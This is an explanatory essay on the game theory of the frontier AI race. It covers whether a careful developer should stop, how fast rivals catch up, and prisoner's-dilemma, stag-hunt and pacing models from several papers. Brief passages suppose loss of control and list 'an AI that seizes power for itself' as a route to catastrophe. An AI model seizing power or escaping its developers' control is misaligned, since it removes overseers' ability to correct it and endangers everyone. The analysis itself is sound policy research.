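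Finally, a company that stops because it thinks its product is too dangerous, and gives up a fortune to do so, sends a stronger signal than one that signs an open letter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are mainly concerned with states, argue that refraining from racing makes a party's opponents substantially less likely to race, because racing persuades others that they must race too. They are more confident that restraint changes how rivals see their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. Their argument is plausible, but a competitor could also read Alder's exit as a sign that Alder was losing.

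*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competitors would respond. Three companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only part of the way, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to that pace would cut it to about 4%.

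The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts, but the comparison is still useful. In the model, one company's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is set up, and that they might not slow down at all.

### How quickly could others take over?

How easily rivals could replace Alder is partly a factual question. Alder's exit could delay dangerous AI for a long time if its rivals are years behind, but customers may hardly notice the exit if the gap is a few weeks.

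The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. After that, 17 models took the lead in turn up to June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days.

These figures make the lead look more contested than it was. Epoch AI counts a change whenever a new model takes first place, even if the same company made both models. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini this way, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Some of the changes were also within the margin of error. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would have lasted somewhat longer.

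But the leading companies were close in capability. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. If either company had stopped that month, the world would still have had a similarly capable model from the other.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Many come from Chinese companies. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and measured how far back it had to go to find a time when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to score higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

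The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks, and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

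The open-weight lag would matter most if all the leading companies stopped together. If only Alder stopped, its nearest replacement would be another leading company, which might be only weeks behind.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that one developer's exit would delay AI progress by only a few weeks, or a few months at most. The delay could be longer because a developer may be close behind the leader only by following the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has to work out the next advance itself, which could take much longer.

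Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways AI companies catch up with one another: researchers change employers, teams reconstruct an advance from public information, and developers train their own models on the outputs of a rival's. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

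In Gan's model of two countries, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction of the gap each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less left to learn. A follower six months behind then takes 12 months to catch up, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Working backwards from it, Gan found that the follower must have been getting 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share in real companies or countries. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so the lag alone doesn't determine the delay.

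Computing power also limits who can replace a developer that stops. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Training on a rival's outputs might make up for a several-fold gap, but probably not a tenfold one. These companies might therefore struggle to keep up their pace if there were no leaders left to copy.

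These are reasons to expect a halt by all the leading companies to do more than a halt by one. If only Alder stops, Cedar can still follow Birch. The extra delay in Gan's model comes from having a single leader, but in June 2026 at least two leading companies had plenty of computing power. One company's halt would probably cause little delay unless that company was well ahead of the rest.

These figures measure how easily rivals could replace a company's capabilities, but its safety work might be harder to replace. If Alder publishes research that makes everyone's models safer, Birch may match Alder's product within weeks and still not want to continue that research.

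### Should a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a careful developer can do more good by continuing than by stopping. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

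The example treats the risks from Alder, Birch and Cedar as rolls of the dice, so this criticism is fair. The 5%, 10% and 20% risks result from the companies' decisions, and one company's decisions might change another's risk. Amodei calls his plan for changing these risks a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to adopt similar practices. It also shares analyses of the risks to help the public oversee the industry.

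He explicitly denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, so his case depends less on the idea that only the winner matters. Even if every project is a separate danger, Alder could offset the risk it adds by making its rivals safer. Its presence raises total risk by 3.6 percentage points. That increase would disappear if Alder's example and research cut Birch's and Cedar's risks by about 14% each, to 8.6% and 17.1%.

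Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible, and Amodei is well placed to observe it. But he heads the company whose existence he is defending, and a competitor's interest in a practice falls well short of a 14% cut in its chance of killing everyone.

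Developers may also overrate their own safety. In Time, Katja Grace described a runner on thin ice who was confident that he could sprint more carefully than another runner, Bob, who presumably thought himself the more careful one. Grace offers this as an analogy, not as a finding about real companies, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. People who think a company is reckless are less likely to work there, so its employees will tend to trust it. They also have no record of past catastrophes to check their confidence against.

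The example shows how such a mistake could do harm. Suppose that only the winner matters and that Cedar, whose real risk is 20%, believes it is as safe as Alder. It calculates that the total risk is 6.5% and would rise to 6.9% if it left, so it follows the safer-developer argument and stays. In fact, its departure would have cut the total risk from 9.5% to 6.9%.

The argument can work even if a company misjudges its own risk. In that version of the example, Alder lowers the total risk by staying as long as its real risk is below 14%, the average of the field it would leave behind, so its estimate could be too low by a factor of nearly three. But Cedar would feel just as sure that it had room for error. Outside inspection could help to distinguish the two companies. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have employee-like access, but inspecting one company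 cannot show that it is safer than its rivals unless someone inspects them too.

A careful developer may also make other developers move faster. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He may be right, but testing the strategy's overall effect would mean comparing our world with an unobservable one in which Anthropic never existed.

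Gan's model of competing companies gives some support to the worry. As the number of companies grows, each one demands a larger reduction in risk before it will accept another month of delay, because it bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates. This result assumes that adding companies doesn't by itself change the industry's total danger. If each new company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the companies may put a smaller share of their computing power into research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

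Faster progress also leaves less time for safety work. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. A company that speeds up its rivals may therefore undo some of the good its safety research does.

Rivals can also gain capabilities from a careful company, not just safety techniques. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on the outputs of its model, Claude. If they did, they used a careful company's work to become more capable, whether or not they also adopted its precautions. The most serious problem with the Race to the Top seems to be that competitors have a commercial reason to copy anything that makes a model more useful, but need some further reason to copy what only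 makes it safer.

A company could try to keep the benefits by stopping work on more capable systems while continuing to publish safety research. That would avoid some of the acceleration, but the company would lose revenue and, before long, access to the most capable models, which safety researchers may need to study. Amodei thinks a company can still encourage better practices without being the leader, though less powerfully.

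The danger of speeding up other developers is a stronger argument against starting a frontier company than against keeping one open. If Alder closed, Birch and Cedar would keep what they had learned from it, but they would have one fewer competitor and no new Alder models to copy. Alder is right to stay open only if its future safety work and example are worth more than these benefits of closing.

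## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether Alder should close depends partly on what Birch and Cedar would do next, and they face the same uncertainty about Alder. Game theory studies choices like these, where each party's best move depends on what the others do. People who think slowing down would put any developer at too great a disadvantage often say that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the subject.

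In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. In the AI version, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, trust doesn't solve the problem, because a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop.

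### One table, four games

Suppose that two evenly matched rivals, Dogwood and Elm, each decide once whether to pause or race. They could be companies or countries. Racing may cause a catastrophe, with probability p if one of them races and q if both do. A catastrophe leaves each of them with −20. Otherwise they get these payoffs, with Dogwood's first:

| | Elm pauses | Elm races |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
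| Dogwood races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once the risk of catastrophe is included, a rival that races alone can expect 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. The one that pauses can expect −20p. If both race, each can expect 2 − 22q. Four pairs of probabilities produce four different games:

| p | q | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3 | 3.75 | −1 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
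| 10% | 15% | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.3 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 25% | 3 | 3.75 | −1 | −3.5 | Chicken |
| 10% | 25% | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | −3.5 | Pausing is always best |

With the lowest risks, Dogwood should race if Elm pauses, because racing gets it 3.75 and pausing gets it 3. It should also race if Elm races, because it would lose 0.2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Elm reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up with −0.2, when each could have had 3 if both had paused.

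At 10% and 15%, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each will hunt the stag only if the other does. Dogwood likewise prefers pausing alongside Elm to racing ahead of it, but if Elm races, Dogwood wants to race too. As with the two airlines deciding whether to screen bags, there is a good equilibrium, in which both pause, and a bad one, in which both race. Ending up in the bad one because neither trusts the other is a coordination failure. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma.

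Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The AI race resembles it if one racer is tolerable but two are very dangerous. With p at 5% and q at 25%, Dogwood wants to race if Elm pauses and to pause if Elm races. In either equilibrium, one races and the other pauses. Each has a reason to convince the other that it will never pause, but if both commit to racing, they get the worst outcome in the table.

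When the risks are 10% and 25%, Dogwood should pause whatever Elm does. This is the only one of the four games in which self-interest is enough to make each side careful, as it is with wearing a seat belt. Dogwood still faces a 10% risk if it pauses and Elm races.

Two comparisons determine which game the rivals are playing. Racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile if 5 − 25p is more than 3, which means p must be below 8%. Racing against a rival that races is worthwhile if 2 − 22q is more than −20p, which means q must be below about 14% when p is 5%, and below about 18% when p is 10%. The prizes are the same in all four games, so only the size of the shared danger matters. Two people could disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma just because one puts the risk from a lone racer at 5% and the other at 10%.

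The table also shows that a pause can be good for the world but bad for the developer that pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Elm is racing, Dogwood can cut the total risk from 10% to 5% by pausing, but it ends up worse off than if it had raced.

This assumes that a second racer adds danger. If only the first system to succeed matters, and the rivals are equally careful, q equals p. Dogwood should then always race if Elm races, which rules out both chicken and the game in which pausing is always best. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if p is below 8% and a stag hunt if p is above 8%.

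### Cutting corners to finish first

Developers choose how carefully to build AI as well as whether to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how carefully to build. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and none of them can drop out.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

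Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams making the same choice, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, its own system becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

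s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The teams gain nothing by skipping precautions, since they all skip the same ones and each still has a 1/n chance of winning.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's caution depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions, because taking more would give the second team a reason to overtake.

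To see what the model implies, suppose that μ is 2, so the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
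| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, the race is more dangerous when teams are hostile or numerous. Less obviously, information about the teams' strength also does harm, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Openness can also lower the risk when the teams are on good terms and capability counts for little. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.1, the risk is 70% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if the teams know each other's capabilities too.

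The model shows how a race can make everyone less careful, but the zeros in the table show that it need not. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster, even human extinction, no worse than losing to a rival. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat needs a different model, in which the prospects for restraint are better.

### Would either side race if the other held back?

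Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) would be a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as supporters of an American race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that these assumptions are good reasons not to race.

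One reason is that racing could lead to war. A nuclear power that expected its rival to gain the means of disabling its weapons might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race against it. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

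The second reason is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the state that built it. The sudden jump needed to leave other states behind would also make the system harder to control, as it would for a company.

Finally, even a system that obeyed its owners would give them enough power to overthrow their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

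If these dangers are large enough, neither state would want to race against a rival that was holding back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other side gets 0. They conclude that each state would race only if it thought the other was likely to, and that methods of checking compliance could make cooperation possible even if they were "far from perfect".

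How much a state needs to trust the other before cooperating depends heavily on the payoffs. Under one set of payoffs, it should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. In the stag hunt between Dogwood and Elm, the threshold is 58%.

The trust required is higher still in another of Katzke and Futerman's examples. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds one, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Calling the AI race a trust dilemma therefore leaves open how much trust the rivals need.

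Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end up with a stag hunt. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the situation, and change one payoff at a time:

| | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
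| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because they see at least five separate routes to catastrophe:

- an AI that seizes power for itself
- people who use an obedient AI to seize power
- a war to stop a rival from finishing first
- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse
- a gradual handover of decisions to machines

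Technical research on making AI do what its developers intend would by itself remove only the first of these dangers. The others require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because there is little point in finding out that a model is dangerous if competition keeps developers from stopping to fix it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but after the third step that order still favors racing. Racing has a higher payoff than restraint if the rival races, and the same payoff if the rival holds back. Only the last step makes restraint attractive, by adding benefits that the rivals would get from working together. Two rivals that simply stopped would not get all of those benefits.

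They could have made a stronger case without assuming any benefits from cooperation. Most of the dangers they list also threaten a country that races alone, yet they never lower that country's payoff to account for them. Lowering it below 3 would have made the game a stag hunt.

They decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. Their final payoffs imply that it should, since the country would get 1 by racing and 0 by not racing. They argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that in July 2025 the world was not yet in a race to AGI. For example, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, and researchers were still moving between countries.

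Two reports from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also look at how beliefs and dangers change the game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model that allows for money earned along the way and for different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of games to include accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

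### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In an unreviewed preprint of May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when it would be in a state's own interest to hold back. Two states each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. If a state that raced finishes first, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The best choice depends on four variables:

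- **The capability gap**, or how far one state is ahead of the other.
- **The winner's advantage**, which runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control**, measured against the value of a safe win. A cost of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- **Technological uncertainty**, or how much doubt there is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

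Different values of these variables produce the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Safe Harmony, both states find it rational to pause. In Preemption, both race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

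The appendix gives formulas for the thresholds between the worlds. When the states are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), both race if the cost of losing control is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Keeping uncertainty at 0.1 but reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

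When one state has a lead, the two no longer have the same incentives. Suppose one is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader should pause, even if its rival races, once the cost passes about 1.4. The weaker state should keep racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those figures, a responsible leader's pause gives its rival a better chance of winning.

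In this model, a government level with its rival would pause without any agreement if it thought extinction was ten times as bad as victory was good. Restraint looks this easy partly because a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely. A state that pauses while a level rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first. A real moratorium, under which nobody built anything, would offer neither state a safe victory, so it would be harder to justify by self-interest alone.

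The 15% is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. They note that such surveys are very uncertain. The calculation excludes any catastrophe caused by the state that finishes second, because the race stops as soon as somebody wins.

They argue that states increasingly perceive the cost as high, which would make a mutual pause more plausible. As evidence, they cite public letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office and that his government's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". A government may also take a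 danger more seriously without rating it above the model's limits.

### What if there is no second chance?

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, argues that restraint over AI can't work as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its rivals hold back because it could retaliate. He says building a superintelligence and firing it "are the same action". If a rival secretly built one and kept it under control, a country that had paused would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

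*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Ash and replies to him. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs D. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below

W / (W + D)

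The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the dividing line and a stag hunt above it. The line is at 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

This formula does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of defeat cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post correctly argues against Ash. In a stag hunt, each side holds back because its own machine is dangerous, so neither side needs the power to retaliate.

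But the fear of defeat does affect how much trust a stag hunt requires. In the game between Dogwood and Elm, pausing while the other raced safely was worth 0. If Ash is right that the one that paused would be "absolutely screwed", −10 might be more realistic. With p at 10% and q at 15%, the game is still a stag hunt, but Dogwood would have to be about 95% sure that Elm was pausing, where 58% was enough before. Ash's argument disputes the premise that a country can afford to be wrong about its rival. It fails to show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does show why mutual restraint might collapse anyway. (How far monitoring could supply that confidence is a separate matter.)

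### What if the prize is worth the risk?

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a passage about military AI that Arbel and Tokson quote. He accepts that there is a danger but disputes the premise that it is large compared with what a country stands to gain or lose. If racing alone were worth 10 to Dogwood instead of 5, Dogwood would race against a pausing Elm until p reached 23%, and the stag hunt in the second row of the table would become a prisoner's dilemma.

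A reader of the forum post similarly suggested that the benefit of winning control of the universe's resources might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe. The reader added that leaders might have a personal stake, since someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may fear dying if it is delayed.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the prize is smaller than it looks. They see AI as a continuing competition with no finish line, in which the leader's methods quickly spread. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI later gave few details of how it had built o1, but rivals could see that reasoning models were worth copying. In economic competition, customers can also switch to a cheaper model if it is good enough.

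If racing alone were worth 4 to Dogwood instead of 5, Dogwood should pause alongside Elm once p passed about 4%. This smaller prize would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the first row into a stag hunt, even though AI would be no more dangerous.

Arbel and Tokson concede that countries and companies have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, and that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting advantage. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to slow such a system down. They may be right, but a government has to decide before it knows whether they are, and may be unwilling to risk its independence on their forecast.

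The size of the prize is also hard to separate from the size of the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the forum post quotes, argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that their economic and military position was at stake. He therefore expects any agreement to be very unstable. Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite conclusion from the same link, because a machine powerful enough to be worth racing for is powerful enough to destroy the winner. Both arguments are sound, but neither settles whether the danger grows faster than the prize as AI becomes more powerful. The answer determines which game the governments would be playing.

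Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, defends the prisoner's dilemma more directly. It lists five conditions that together produce a trap:

1. There are several independent parties.
2. Each chooses between cooperating and defecting, and defecting harms the others.
3. Defecting pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated.
5. Enforcing cooperation is difficult.

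Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Despite international talks on controlling weapons, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

Only the third condition is in dispute. It holds for drones, because a drone is very unlikely to wipe out the army that launches it along with everyone else. An army with more drones is stronger, whatever the enemy does. The example shows how quickly states race to build a weapon that mainly endangers the enemy, but it is poor evidence about a technology that could kill both sides.

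### Is there a trap at all?

Some people who welcome rapid AI progress deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the people building AI would enjoy many of its benefits and suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so their interests roughly match the world's. Tariffs, export controls and regulation also already slow AI down. Politicians get the credit for imposing these measures, while the harm from the delay is spread across the whole world. If so, competition may be correcting for too much caution.

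This argument is against a premise of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that both sides would be better off if neither raced. Suppose that a mutual race was worth 4 to each side instead of 2, because AI brought cures and wealth sooner, and that p was 1% and q was 2%. Each side would then expect 3.52 from racing together and only 3 from pausing together. Game theorists call this deadlock. Both sides race because they want to, and an agreement to stop would make them worse off.

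The race could be a deadlock if the danger is small, but a shared fate doesn't prove that it is one. If Elm is already racing in the prisoner's dilemma, Dogwood's decision to race adds 5 percentage points to the total risk. Dogwood weighs only the harm that this increase could do to itself, so the harm to Elm and everybody else is an externality. A small lead could also determine whether a company makes huge profits or goes bankrupt, or whether a state is secure or subordinate. Both rivals can therefore take more risk than either would alone.

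The length of the pause also matters. A permanent ban would give up everything good that advanced AI might bring, and many people who think the risk of disaster is above 10% would still oppose one. Taking an extra year or two to test a dangerous system would give up far less. The same two rivals could be in deadlock over a permanent ban and in a stag hunt over a year of testing, so AI companies' unwillingness to stop forever doesn't show that they are happy with their present speed.

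People who deny that companies are in this trap argue that if companies would prefer everyone to slow down, they should lobby for rules that bind all of them while continuing to race. When the sceptics proposed this test, they saw no sign of such lobbying. Amodei has since argued publicly for pacing the whole industry, as we would expect from at least one company if the trap were real. His essays are weaker evidence than sustained lobbying for a rule that would cost Anthropic money, since a company can call for collective restraint while expecting that it will never happen.

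## Can rivals slow down without anyone to force them?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

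Rivals may not always need an enforcer to slow down, because AI developers repeatedly decide how fast to go, and each can respond to what the others did last time. Game theorists call this repeated play. It allows retaliation, since a company that races this year may find its rival racing next year.

The threat can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, Dogwood and Elm each got 3 if both paused, 3.75 if it raced alone, and −0.2 if both raced. Suppose they play this game every year, and each pauses until the other races, then races every year after that. If Dogwood races, it gets 0.75 more this year than it would by pausing, but 3.2 less in every later year. Pausing is better if the game has at least a 19% chance each year of continuing to the next.

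That is encouraging, but the calculation is too simple. A catastrophe would end the game, so there might be no next year in which to retaliate. A developer that raced this year would also start next year ahead.

### Two companies and a safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both complications. The two economists published this second model in September, after Amodei had called for pacing the frontier, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

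Two companies each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of all its past development. Safety, which covers technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. The danger never falls, and may rise, as the leader gets further above the line. The follower's capability does not affect the danger.

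Until a disaster happens, a company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a company gains from its own capability, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's capability. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together.

The danger can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the safety line worth exactly as much to a company as the real, changing danger does. What happens depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

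- (1 − g)(α − β)
- (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table also converts the rates to yearly risks, which are easier to grasp, assuming that two companies racing side by side would double their profits every year.

| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 29% | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
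| 0.5 to 1.0 | 29% to 50% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1.0 | Above 50% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not |

At the lower cutoff, racing together stops being better for the companies than pacing together. If racing doubles their profits in a year, pacing at half speed multiplies them by 1.41, so racing is better as long as the chance of surviving the year is above 1.41/2, or 71%.

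The upper cutoff comes from the case where a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the leader races for a year instead of pacing, its profits are twice as high, because it keeps the whole benefit of its own extra capability and its rival's progress hurts it equally either way. It will therefore accept up to a 50% chance of disaster.

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. It is an externality, the harm that one company's racing does to the other's profits.

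The companies in the model accept these appalling risks because they care only about money and would lose only future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted any of the wider losses, and real executives presumably also care about staying alive. The example's companies are also very impatient. With the conversion used here, they value a dollar a year from now at 12.5 cents. The percentages therefore don't show what risks OpenAI or Anthropic would tolerate. The middle row is more useful because it shows that the same two companies, facing the same danger, could settle into either racing or restraint.

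Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, both by making the technology less dangerous and by letting companies pace at a higher speed, which leaves them less to gain by racing. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.6 whenever capabilities are above the line. If safety progresses at a speed g of 0.5, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Raising g to 0.75 halves the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. The danger is then above both cutoffs, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

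A bad starting point can rule out restraint even when pacing is an equilibrium. If capabilities are a little above the safety line, equally advanced companies pause until safety catches up, then advance only as fast as safety does. If safety is far behind, they race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting while still facing danger. Someone who believes that safety is already far behind AI capabilities can therefore take little comfort from this model.

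### Why slowing down alone fails

In the region where pacing and racing are both possible outcomes, both companies do better if they pace together. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together from the safety line is worth 0.4 to each company relative to its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing together. But a company can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down.

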